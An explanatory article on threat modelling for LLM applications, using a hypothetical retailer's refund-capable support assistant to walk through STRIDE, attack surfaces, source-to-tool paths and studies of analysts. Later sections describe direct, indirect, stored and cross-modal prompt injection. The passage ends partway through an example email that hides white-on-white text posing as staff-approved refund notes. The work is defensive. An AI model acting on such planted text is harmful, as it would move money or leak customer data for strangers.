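# Threat modelling for applications built on large language models, and how a quarterly review keeps it current

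## What an LLM application is and what a threat model records

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong with a system's security, what its owners do about it, and what risk remains. An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text by predicting one fragment after another, and uses the reply. The term covers the model and everything around it, including the instructions developers write for it, the data stores, the functions it can call and the screen the user types into. Threat models for these applications mainly address three dangers. An outsider's text may make the model follow an attacker's instructions (prompt injection), the application may disclose information to someone not entitled to it (data leakage), or it may use a legitimate function in a harmful way (tool misuse). All three depend on details that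 keep changing, which is a reason to review the threat model on a schedule, such as every quarter.

A hypothetical online retailer runs a support assistant. Customers reach it through a chat window on the website or by email. The assistant draws on a document store that holds the retailer's returns policy and the product reviews that shoppers post. Besides producing text, it can read a customer's order record, issue a refund of up to £100 and send an email.

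Those last three are its capabilities, meaning things the application can read, change or send on the model's request. The assistant also has three untrusted sources, meaning places where someone other than the retailer can write text that reaches it: the web chat, incoming email and the product reviews. The reviews are easy to overlook because they sit in the retailer's own database next to documents its staff wrote.

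### One request from start to finish

A customer opens a retailer's chat window, gives her order number and asks for a refund because her kettle arrived with a cracked lid. Before the model receives any of this, the application assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets for one reply. The system prompt comes first. It contains the developers' standing instructions on the assistant's tone, the refund policy and the cases to hand over to a human. Descriptions of the tools follow. A tool is a function the model can ask the application to run, and each description gives the function's name, its purpose and the details it needs. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* states that the company's service inserts these descriptions into the system message, so the model processes them as text too. The application then performs retrieval, which means it searches its document store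 for passages related to the customer's message. It finds a paragraph of the returns policy and two reviews of the kettle, and adds them to the context. The customer's message goes last.

The model's first reply is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the order-lookup tool and the order number. The call has no effect on the retailer's systems until the retailer's code acts on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The code queries the database and sends the model a second request. Because the model keeps no memory between requests, this one contains the whole of the first, plus the tool call and the order record. The model replies with a call to the refund tool for £35. The code issues the refund and sends a third request with the confirmation added, and the model writes the answer that the customer sees. An application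 in which the model chooses a series of tool calls like this is an agent.

By the third request the context looks like this:

| Part of the context | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The retailer's developers |
| Returns policy | The retailer's staff |
| Two kettle reviews | Any shopper who posts a review |
| Customer's message | Anyone who opens the chat window |
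| Call to the order-lookup tool | The model |
| Order record | The retailer's database |
| Call to the refund tool | The model |
| Refund confirmation | The retailer's payment system |

In this design, the retailer's code sits between the model and every tool, so developers can add checks there. But Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, on its own servers and usually passes the results to the model before the application receives anything. If the retailer turned on web search, it would add a fourth untrusted source, and its code couldn't inspect the pages before the model received them.

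### Why the model receives a single text

A chat window shows messages in separate speech bubbles, but the model receives them as one continuous sequence. *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens", where tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes. Special markers in the sequence show where each message begins and whose it is. If a developer leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, some models will continue the user's message instead of answering it.

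OpenAI (2025) gives a complete example in its guide to Harmony, the format it trained its gpt-oss models on. A single string, divided only by the markers, contains the system message, the developer's instructions, the definitions of three functions, a question about the weather in San Francisco, the model's reasoning, the call to the weather function and the result (20 degrees and sunny).

The markers do have some effect. When instructions conflict, the gpt-oss models apply an order of priority: system message first, then developer, user, the model's own earlier output, and tool results last. A hostile sentence in a tool result should therefore lose to the retailer's instructions, but the model learned this ranking, and no separate code enforces it. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit for output format. Describing a format in the prompt influences the model without guaranteeing compliance,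 so developers who need a guarantee have to enforce the format in code. The ranking also depends on where the application places each piece of text. If the retailer's developers paste the kettle reviews into the system prompt, a shopper's words get the same priority as the retailer's instructions.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* contrasts this with conventional software, which treats untrusted input as data. In an AI system, instructions and conversation share one input stream, and the model may act on text that its owner meant it only to summarise. Microsoft therefore counts the code that assembles the prompt as a security boundary. In the retailer's application, that code is the few dozen lines that decide which reviews go into the prompt and where.

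### The vocabulary of threat modelling

An asset is anything worth protecting. The glossary of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2020) gives examples such as major applications, personnel and equipment. The retailer's assets include the order records, the refund money and customers' trust in email from its address. Microsoft adds assets that an inventory of servers would miss, such as the integrity of prompts and of an agent's actions, and notes that teams often under-protect abstract assets.

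An attacker, or adversary in CISA's glossary, is a person, group, organisation or government that does harm or intends to. A threat is an action that could cause harm. For example, someone could post a review whose text leads the assistant to email a stranger's order details to an outside address. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* notes that some security specialists also use "threat" for the attacker, so it helps to check which sense a document intends.

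A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. If the order-lookup code accepts any order number without checking whose order it is, that is a programming flaw a developer can fix. The model's tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear in the context is harder to classify. In *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, the security consultant GTKlondike recalls that when OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, began its list of the top ten risks for LLM applications, participants disagreed over which traits of a model were vulnerabilities and which were features. The glossary entry for *vulnerability* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects eighteen definitions. A few require a flaw or a bug, and it is debatable whether the model's tendency meets those. The broadest, a condition that enables a threat event to occur, easily covers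 it. That definition is the useful one here because the retailer has to plan around the tendency whether or not anyone can patch it.

A control is an action or tool that removes or reduces a vulnerability, or limits the resulting loss. The £100 ceiling on refunds limits the loss but leaves every weakness in place. The definition in lecture notes in Brooklyn College's *Information Security* is slightly too narrow, because it covers only removing or reducing a vulnerability.

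NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* describes risk as typically a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely it is. Many organisations multiply the two. Microsoft objects that this misleads at very large scale, where something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day, and proposes setting priorities by harm alone and using likelihood to shape the response. If the retailer's assistant handles only 2,000 conversations a day, a one-in-a-million accident happens about once in sixteen months. But an attacker who finds that a trick works one time in a thousand can try it a thousand times, so a low likelihood calls for caution at any scale.

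A trust boundary is a line across which data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. GTKlondike drew three for a generic LLM application. One separates the model from outside sources of text such as users, websites and email, another from the functions it can call, and a third from private data. Traffic across the first boundary needs checking in both directions, because an outsider who can shape the model's input can also shape its output, which goes on to other users and other software. The retailer's document store doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because it is a private data store full of text that strangers wrote. A team that draws it as one box inside the boundary will probably overlook the reviews as a source of untrusted text.

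Designers can distrust the model itself to different degrees. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, nccdavid (2024) of the security consultancy NCC Group argued that they should treat a language model as a potential attacker and deny it access to anything they would not give an attacker. Taken literally, this rule would make the retailer's assistant unworkable, because no shop would let an attacker issue refunds. GTKlondike's version is easier to follow. It gives the model the permissions of an ordinary user and enforces them in the data stores and functions, outside the model. The assistant serving the kettle customer could then read only her orders.

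### Neighbouring kinds of security work

Threat models, risk assessments and penetration tests overlap. NIST's *threat modeling* entry defines the practice as "a form of risk assessment" that models both the attack and the defence of a particular thing, such as an application or a piece of data. In practice, the difference is scope. A risk assessment, as NIST's guide describes it, can cover a whole organisation and includes human error, equipment failure and natural disruption as well as deliberate attack. The retailer's risk assessment would weigh refund fraud against a warehouse fire, while its threat model for the assistant would trace how text in a review could lead to a payment and which check should prevent it.

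A penetration test is an authorised attack on the system. For example, testers post a hostile review on a trial copy of the shop and see whether money moves. Evolve Security's *Threat Modeling* describes threat models and penetration tests as complementary, because the threat model identifies what to test and the test shows whether the defences work. Without a threat model, testers tend to cover whatever they happen to think of, and until they run the test, the model's assumptions about how the software behaves remain unchecked.

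### The four questions

Most current methods of threat modelling follow four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, worked out between 2006 and 2014. In slightly different words from his, they are:

1. What is the team working on?
2. What can go wrong with it?
3. How will the team deal with those problems?
4. Did the team do a good job?

In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) defends the wording of the four questions almost phrase by phrase. "Working on" is deliberate, because "building" would push a team to analyse the entire product every time, including the finished parts, whereas "working on" lets it consider only what it is changing now. For the retailer, the first full answer is a diagram of the request described above, with the sources, tools and trust boundaries marked. A later answer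 might be just "we are adding a tool that changes delivery addresses".

The second question does not use the word "threat", so that people without security training can answer it and nobody spends the meeting arguing over definitions. Teams that want more structure can work through a checklist such as STRIDE, which sorts threats into six categories.

Deciding what to do about a threat can involve more than fixing it. Shostack names four options, and the retailer could use all of them. It could mitigate a threat by having the lookup code check who owns an order, or eliminate one by removing reviews from the document store. It could accept that a few small fraudulent refunds will get through, or transfer part of the loss to an insurer. Microsoft also recommends that teams write down what the system must never do, whatever the benefit. For example, the retailer might decide that the assistant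 must never email order details to any address except the one on the order.

The fourth question started as a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram, whether the team found threats, and whether anyone fixed them. Shostack later widened it to ask whether the work was effective and worth the time, and he counts a falling number of penetration-test findings as one long-run sign that it was. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, the question is whether the team did "a good enough job". Shostack accepts that this wording suits beginners but thinks it draws attention away from the longer view.

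The questions were devised for conventional software, and Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* maintains that AI systems break many of the old assumptions, above all that the same input leads to the same behaviour. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, finds that ordinary data-flow diagrams need no new notation to represent an LLM or servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The two positions are compatible. The first question still applies unchanged, but the second needs new answers, which is why Shostack wrote a separate checklist for the LLM parts of a system. The fourth question becomes harder to answer. Shostack judges the best available defences against LLM problems to be probabilistic rather than reliable, and one clean test of a probabilistic defence proves little.

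### A description with a date on it

The answers to the four questions apply to a particular version of the system and to what attackers know at the time. NIST's guide describes the validity of risk assessments in general as "bounded in time" because systems, threats and surroundings all change. The retailer's threat model could become out of date even if nobody changes the assistant's main code. The model's supplier might release a new version that the developers switch to, or a manager might raise the refund ceiling from £100 to £250. Someone in marketing might add customers' questions to the document store, which would give strangers another place to enter text.

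Attackers change too, and the retailer can't control that. Shostack compares the flow of new LLM security issues to new songs appearing on Spotify, and he left defences out of his checklist partly because they are changing faster than the threats. The Threat Modeling Manifesto lists "continuous refinement over a single delivery" among its values, and Microsoft recommends reviewing the work often. None of them sets an interval. NIST comes closest, but asks only that the frequency of assessment suit its purpose and scope.

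## Mapping the attack surface for the first time

The first threat model of an application becomes the baseline for every later review. Its main product is a map of the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can put data into a system, take data out or cause an action. For conventional software, many teams draw this map with STRIDE, Microsoft's six-category checklist. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) breaks the method into four steps. The analyst draws the system, matches each part of the drawing to the categories that apply, works out concrete threats and writes them down. All four steps work for an LLM application, with some changes.

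### Drawing the system

A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element. External entities are people and systems outside the application, processes are running software, data stores hold information, and data flows are the arrows that show information moving between the others. Analysts usually begin with a context diagram, which shows the whole system as one box among its users and suppliers. They then draw what is inside the box to produce a level 1 diagram, which is often detailed enough.

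The level 1 diagram of the retailer's assistant has five external entities: customers on web chat, people who send email, shoppers who post reviews, the retailer's staff and the payment system. It has two processes (the application's code and the model) and two data stores (the document store and the order database). Twelve arrows connect them. Four carry messages in and answers out by chat and email. Two show staff and shoppers writing to the document store, and two show the code reading from both stores. The last four carry refund requests and confirmations to and from the payment system, and contexts and replies to and from the model.

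The analyst also writes down assumptions, for example that the website's sign-in works. These determine which threats are worth considering. Scandariato and colleagues found that many of the mistakes in one category of their study came from teams misreading the assumptions.

The next step is to draw the trust boundaries. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) draws eight for an assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors. They surround the user, the patient-record platform, outside services such as a translator, the code that plans and runs tasks, the model, the outside repository that supplies new model versions, the software that manages those versions, and the logs. The retailer's team might well have missed the boundaries around the repository, because new model versions come from outside, and around the logs, which hold copies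 of customers' conversations.

Their rule for using the boundaries is riskier. They treat every flow across a boundary as suspect, but trust the components inside one and generally don't analyse them directly. In their system, one boundary encloses both the task-planning code and a data store that holds users' prompts and material from outside services. A stranger's text could travel from the store to the planner without crossing a boundary. The retailer would have the same problem with its reviews, but can avoid it by drawing the boundary through the document store, with the returns policy on one side and the reviews on the other.

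Then the team lists the assets and attaches each one to the diagram. The order records go on the order database, the refund money on the arrow to the payment system, and customers' trust in the retailer's email on the outgoing email arrow. If an asset doesn't fit anywhere, the diagram is missing something.

### Applying STRIDE to each element

The name STRIDE is made of the initials of its six categories:

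| Category | Meaning | Example in the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another user or program | Someone writes from a forged email address and asks about a customer's order |
| Tampering | Changing data or software illegitimately | A shopper hides instructions in a review, which alters the context the model works from |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A customer denies asking for a refund, and the logs hold the tool call but not the conversation |
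| Information disclosure | Obtaining information one has no right to | An answer includes another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | A script opens thousands of chats and uses up the month's budget for model calls |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A visitor talks the assistant into a late refund that only a manager may approve |

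In the standard scheme, analysts check external entities for spoofing and repudiation; data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service; and processes for all six categories. (Nagaraja and Bahsi also check data stores for repudiation.) The retailer's diagram therefore has 5 × 2 + 12 × 3 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 64 combinations of element and category, and each can include several threats.

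That is a lot for a small assistant, and STRIDE's manual allows a shortcut called reduction, in which the analyst examines a group of similar elements only once. The retailer should use it sparingly. A chat customer can sign in and the sender of an email can't, and several of the defences below depend on that difference, even though chat messages and emails look like the same kind of flow.

The symbol used for the model determines which threats the team checks it for. Nagaraja and Bahsi considered drawing theirs as a data store, but the scheme doesn't list spoofing or elevation of privilege as threats to a data store. They settled on a process, because the model handles requests actively and they planned to run it on their own machines. Had they called a supplier's model over the internet, they would have drawn it as an external entity, with spoofing and repudiation as its main threats. The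 retailer does use a supplier's model, so under that rule it would never check the model itself for tampering or elevation of privilege, the two categories under which analysts usually file prompt injection. It is safer to draw the model as a process wherever it runs, although this adds four boxes to fill in.

Analysts disagree about whether prompt injection belongs under tampering or elevation of privilege in STRIDE. Nagaraja and Bahsi classify it as tampering and found it in two places, the flow from the user to the web application and the model itself. Other methods classify it as elevation of privilege. Shostack treats the entries in his LLM checklist as aids for finding threats, and warns that a specific threat may not fit neatly into any of them. The STRIDE categories can be used the same way, so choosing the right category matters less than listing the threat once, with all the elements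 it affects.

### Writing the threats down

STRIDE prescribes no format for the record. The students in the study by Scandariato and colleagues wrote misuse cases, which describe an attack step by step and mark the points where the owner could prevent or detect it. On average they spent as long writing threats up as finding them. A retailer that intends to revise its record every quarter will want something shorter:

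| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Instructions in a review lead the model to issue a refund that nobody asked for |
| Elements | Document store, model, flow to the payment system |
| Asset | Refund money |
| Controls | The refund tool accepts only the signed-in customer's orders; £100 ceiling |
| What remains | Unwanted refunds to genuine customers |
| Owner | The engineer in charge of the refund tool |
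| Last checked | Date, model version and list of active tools |

The owner should be a named person who can change the control. The next reviewer needs the last field to know what the entry described.

### How to measure an attack surface

The record lists threats one at a time, so it doesn't show whether the system as a whole is more exposed than it was last quarter. To measure overall exposure, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* that we count a system's opportunities for attack instead of its bugs. They identified twenty kinds of feature that attackers often used against Windows, such as open network connections and guest accounts, weighted each by their own judgement of how attractive it was to attackers, and added up the totals for seven versions of Windows. Windows Server 2003 had the lowest total, which agreed with how well the versions had withstood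 the worms of the time. When Manadhata and Wing tried the method on four versions of Linux, they found no systematic way to set the weights and had to count every feature equally.

*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) replaced the intuitive idea of an attack surface with a formal definition, the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩. M is the set of entry and exit points, which are methods (functions in the system's code) that receive data from outside or send data out. Both can be indirect. For example, a function with no direct contact with the outside is still an entry point if another function passes it outside data. C is the set of channels, which are the means of connecting to the system, such as a network socket. I is the set of untrusted data items, which are stored data that the system shares with the attacker, such as a file that an attacker writes and the system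 later reads.

Each of these resources counts in proportion to its damage potential, d, divided by the effort, e, that an attacker needs to use it. The measurement is three totals:

⟨ Σ d(m)/e(m), Σ d(c)/e(c), Σ d(i)/e(i) ⟩

with the sums running over the methods m in M, the channels c in C and the data items i in I. Manadhata and Wing estimate a method's damage potential from the privileges it runs with, a channel's from its protocol and a data item's from its type. Effort comes from the access rights the attacker must first acquire. A refund function that works for any visitor therefore contributes more than the same function behind a sign-in.

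They also proved that if versions A and B of a system are alike except that A's attack surface contains all of B's and more, then every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and A has at least one that B lacks. A release that only adds tools or sources therefore always enlarges the surface. They acknowledge that the measure compares only similar systems in the same surroundings and does not account for the attacker's skill, and that a large surface does not mean the code has many vulnerabilities.

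The retailer's assistant fits Manadhata and Wing's definitions. The functions that receive chat messages and email are entry points, the function that sends email is an exit point, and the reviews are untrusted data items.

### When any text can act as an instruction

The weights carry over less well. Manadhata and Wing weight a data item by its type, which limits the harm it can do. An attacker can put executable code in a file but not in a registry entry (a stored setting), so the file gets the higher weight. By this method, a product review would get a weight about as low as a registry entry's because it is plain text, even though plain text in the model's context can work as an instruction. The harm then depends on which tools the application offers at that moment. For example, a review that is only a nuisance when the model has no tools becomes a financial risk when it has a refund tool.

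The effort an attack requires also changes. In the formal model, an attacker needs access rights to a resource to use it. Here, an attacker needs only a shopper's account to post a review, and if the model follows the text, the refund runs with the application's rights. There are also more indirect entry points. In ordinary software, a review passes through the few functions that store and display it, but in the assistant, the model's reply can depend on anything in the context. Text from a review can therefore affect the details of any tool call, which makes every tool an indirect entry point for every source.

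The useful unit for an LLM application is therefore a path, which pairs one untrusted source with one capability that text from that source could cause the application to use. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 198 works on attacks and defences, includes both among the design choices it examines, under the names "origin of the prompt's input" and "access to resources".

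The retailer's three untrusted sources and three capabilities give nine possible paths (3 × 3). The team should start by assuming that all nine are open, because nothing in the model reliably closes any of them.

Checks in the retailer's own code can do that. Suppose its developers add three. The order and refund tools take the customer's identity from the website's sign-in, where the model can't alter it, and reject any order that belongs to someone else. The email tool sends only to the address on an order. And because anyone can forge a sender's address, the code offers neither the order tool nor the refund tool in a conversation that began by email, and answers with a link to sign in. The nine paths then look like this:

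| Source | Read an order record | Issue a refund | Send an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat | Only the signed-in customer's orders | Only on that customer's orders, to the original card, up to £100 | Only to the address on the order |
| Incoming email | Removed | Removed | Only a reply, and only if the sender's address is on an order |
| Product reviews | Only the orders of the customer who is chatting | Only on that customer's orders, to the original card, up to £100 | Only to the address on the order |

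Two paths are gone and the other seven are narrower, without the model having to recognise an attack. A hostile review can still trigger a refund and lose the retailer money, but the refund goes to whichever customer happened to ask about the kettle, so a stranger has little to gain. A dishonest customer could post the review and then open a chat about her own order, although she could just as well type the same words into the chat. Removing reviews from the document store would close every path in the bottom row, but the assistant could no longer tell customers what other buyers thought of the kettle.

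The number of attack paths doesn't measure risk, so a drop from nine to seven doesn't show that the assistant is safer. If the team treated chat and email as a single source called "messages", nine paths would become six, but the assistant would be just as exposed. If a manager raised the refund ceiling, a fraudulent refund could be larger without any change in the count. The paths also differ greatly in the harm they allow. A customer who gets the assistant to read her own order has achieved nothing, while one hostile review can reach everyone who asks about the product.

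The table also has no cell for combinations of tools. Reading an order and sending an email are both routine, but together they could deliver a customer's address to a stranger. The restriction on the email tool blocks that combination in all three rows, so it is the most valuable of the three checks even though it removes no path. The table also leaves out the assistant's ordinary answers, which are an exit point but not a tool.

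The nine cells are useful as a checklist. The team can go through them in an afternoon and write down what would stop the attack in each one. When someone proposes a new source, the team can easily see which cells to fill in.

### Methods made for LLM applications

Several researchers think STRIDE needs more adaptation than this. Tete (2024) made an early attempt in *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications*, applying STRIDE and Shostack's four questions to a medical chatbot built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Nagaraja and Bahsi criticise this work for listing threats without linking them to specific components, which leaves a team unsure what to fix.

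Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, go further by rewriting the six categories for machine learning. They also divide the attack surface into five layers: the user interface, the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data sources. The layers help a team consider places that a drawing of one customer's request leaves out, such as the storage that holds the model and the suppliers of its training data.

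The rewritten categories work less well than the originals for a business that only uses a model. Spoofing becomes impersonating a model, as when a site offers free access to a famous one to record what people type. Tampering becomes poisoning the training data or the model. Information disclosure becomes model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data by querying the model repeatedly. The retailer's most likely leak is an order record that appears in the wrong customer's chat. That fits the original information disclosure category but has no obvious place in the new one, so a team that used only the rewritten list could miss it.

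Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their approach on a sandboxed chatbot running on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and took customers' emails into its context. The researchers wrote 50 attack prompts, ten in each of five groups, and ran each prompt three times. Two reviewers judged whether each reply went outside the chatbot's proper scope, revealed its system prompt or contained prohibited material. Without defences, 80% of attempts succeeded. That fell to 15% after the researchers stripped markup from retrieved documents and wrapped the documents in labelled delimiters.

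These numbers are weak evidence about the method of threat modelling. Two defences worked against a fixed set of prompts on one small model, but nobody revised the prompts to get round the defences. No second team used plain STRIDE, so nobody knows whether the new categories helped to find anything. Some of the reported rates are also odd, because each group had 30 attempts and no whole number of successes out of 30 gives 85%, 75% or 15%. The researchers acknowledge that their main limitation is relying on a single sandbox study.

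The healthcare work describes the system more thoroughly but includes no test. The diagram by Nagaraja and Bahsi contains five entities, 33 flows, seven processes and four data stores. Their rules produce 167 combinations of element and threat category from these. For lack of space, they published the analysis of only one element of each kind, which covers 15 of those combinations. They add detail about components and a taxonomy that puts ordinary attacks, such as stolen passwords, beside attacks on the model. They leave out poisoned training data, which they consider a matter for the supplier's contract. They also leave out people's over-reliance on the model's answers, an omission that would be hard to defend in a hospital.

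In a follow-up, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) kept the eight boundaries but started from three attacker goals, which were to interfere with treatment, leak patient records or cut off access. They used attack trees to trace the ways of reaching each goal. This suits LLM applications well because it catches combinations of threats that an element-by-element list splits up. The retailer could do a rough version by asking how money might leave, or how an address might reach a stranger, and working backwards through the diagram. However, only the first goal has a published analysis, and the researchers leave validation by clinicians and security practitioners to future work.

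PHANTOM-B, Shostack's checklist, is the lightest of these methods and relies on STRIDE to cover the system as a whole. Its eight prompts are prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person), non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. About half of these problems can arise without an attacker. PHANTOM-B has a place for problems that don't fit naturally into STRIDE, such as the retailer's assistant inventing a 90-day returns period, or staff no longer checking its refunds because it is usually right. But data leakage and tool misuse have no entries of their own and fall under over-reliance and missing security engineering, where a hurried team may not think to look. Shostack reports no trial of the method and suggests that people try it and decide for themselves.

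None of these methods comes with evidence that it finds more threats than plain STRIDE. Until someone runs that comparison, the retailer could reasonably use STRIDE on the diagram, PHANTOM-B on the model and the table of paths to connect them. Using all three takes perhaps an extra day and covers most of what each misses alone.

### How well people find threats

All of this depends on the people doing the analysis, whom researchers have studied less than one might expect. Scandariato and colleagues watched 57 master's students apply STRIDE over three years of a university course. In the first two years, ten teams (41 students) analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers, working from about 50 pages of documentation. They had attended three two-and-a-half-hour lectures, reportedly more training than most Microsoft practitioners received. Two experts checked their reports against STRIDE's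 published catalogue of threats.

The average team spent 25 hours on the task. It found 21 genuine threats, missed 39 and reported about five that were wrong. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 0.81. Recall, the share of existing threats that the team found, averaged 0.36. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour spent looking for them.

In the third year, four teams (16 students) analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls. Their diagrams were more than three times as large, and the work took almost 74 hours on average. Precision was 0.76, recall was 0.31 and output was 0.5 threats an hour. With four teams, the drop in output was not statistically significant.

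In the first two years, the researchers found no correlation between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats it found. Results varied widely. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Most students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and they seemed unaware of how much they had overlooked. A team that feels good about its first threat model may also have missed many threats.

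The study is limited because it involved students, one type of system and time sheets that the teams filled in themselves. A more important limit for LLM applications is that the experts counted a threat as found or missed only if it appeared in the catalogue. The recall figure therefore measures how well people work through a list of known threats, not whether they would think of a new one. A team facing a kind of attack that isn't in any catalogue yet could do worse.

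Working professionals seem to do better, though the evidence is of a different kind. *The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researchers introduced threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. The 25 participants made up 37% of the staff and averaged nearly 15 years' experience in information technology and security. They learned Center of Gravity, a method of military origin, instead of STRIDE. In this method, the analyst states an objective, identifies the one asset on which everything else depends, works out what that asset needs and what could break it, and then produces a defence plan. After an hour's class, each participant applied the method to their own job, which took 37 minutes on average.

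The participants proposed 147 defensive measures. By their own assessment, 33% were new, 31% would improve something the organisation already did, and 36% were already in place. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats identified, and that 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. Thirty days later, 20 participants said they used the method regularly. Over 120 days, the measures the organisation adopted blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led to the repair of three vulnerabilities in web servers.

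Those are impressive results for two hours of each person's time, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't establish that the method produced them. Experienced staff might have found the same gaps if given an hour to think. The participants were also volunteers, and the two judges were senior people in the organisation under study. Other defences might have stopped some of the 541 blocked attempts, so the number of breaches prevented may be lower.

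Both studies found that most of what people write down in a threat model is right. Only Scandariato and colleagues measured what people missed, and they found that people missed most of the threats. Neither study involved an LLM application, and it would be optimistic to expect people to find a larger share of the threats in newer technology.

The student teams missed the most threats in two categories, information disclosure and denial of service, but the researchers saw no particular threat in either that the teams kept forgetting. This suggests that different groups may miss different threats, so the retailer could have two groups fill in the table of paths separately and then merge their lists. The study didn't test this, but it would take little more than another afternoon. Threats that both groups miss will stay off the list unless the quarterly review covers old parts of the diagram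 as well as new ones.

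## Prompt injection: how outside text becomes an instruction

Because of prompt injection, the retailer's team had to assume that any of its three sources of outside text could trigger any of its three tools. Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, an older database attack that also exploits software that mixes trusted and untrusted text. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which attackers directly trick a model into saying something embarrassing or forbidden. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as the model supplier's problem, even though it puts their own customers' data at risk.

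### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website has a box for order numbers, and its code pastes whatever a visitor types into the middle of an SQL command. A visitor who types punctuation that ends the order number early can add a command of their own, and the database will run it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the database a command with a blank in it, then sending the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database treats that text as a value, whatever it contains.

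A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation between them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no equivalent distinction. Inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".

The model uses all the tokens in its context to calculate which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Nothing in this process sorts the tokens into commands and content. The model writes tool calls in the same way, so any sentence in the context can affect whether the model issues a refund.

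Training a model to rank the system prompt above tool results, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, only lowers the odds that it will obey a hostile sentence. An attacker can try an unlimited number of wordings to raise them again. For the same reason, David C advises against filters that block known bad phrases.

Better labels would not fully solve the problem, because a support assistant is supposed to act on what strangers write. An email that asks for a refund is both information about a customer and a request. An assistant that ignored every request in its incoming mail would be safe but useless. It has to judge which requests are legitimate, which a database never has to do with an order number.

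David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into acting for them. The retailer's assistant can issue refunds and the sender of an email can't, so the sender tries to make the assistant issue one. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He thinks nothing is likely to eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. Owners can only make attacks rarer and less harmful, and if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

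### Four kinds of injection

| Kind | Who writes the text | Where it waits | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The person using the application | Nowhere | In the same conversation |
| Indirect | Someone else | In an email, web page or document | When the application reads that item |
| Stored | Anyone who can write to something the application keeps | In a document store or the assistant's saved notes | Whenever the application retrieves it, possibly months later and for many users |
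| Cross-modal | Any of these people | In an image, a sound recording or the appearance of a page | When the model processes the image or sound |

The kinds of injection overlap. A hostile product review is both indirect and stored, and a photograph of a cracked kettle with writing on it could be direct and cross-modal. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) don't separate direct from indirect injection in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They also point out that the person entering the text may not have written it, since an innocent user may paste it in from an attacker's website.

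The distinctions still help the retailer, because different checks work against each kind of injection. A sign-in shows who is typing in the chat window, but not who wrote a review. A direct attack usually ends with the conversation, whereas a stored one remains until someone finds and deletes it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked up older copies of web pages that contained injections in October 2025. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. Assistants that save notes between conversations can also store injected text. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) lists poisoned memory as one of four attacks on agents that researchers published in July 2026.

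Cross-modal attacks get past checks that look only at text. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a web page that drew its instructions as a picture. The page didn't contain the words as text, but software that reads writing in images could still pick them up. The instructions don't have to be hidden from people, either. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses pages with visible instructions that conceal their purpose, and revises the pages for up to ten rounds against each defence.

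### From an email to an attempted refund

A man has bought a £90 coffee grinder from the retailer and wants his money back without returning it. The developers of the retailer's assistant have not yet added the three checks described earlier.

1. He emails the support address. The visible part of the message asks about a delivery. Another passage, in white letters on a white background, imitates the retailer's internal notes and presents a refund as something staff have already approved.
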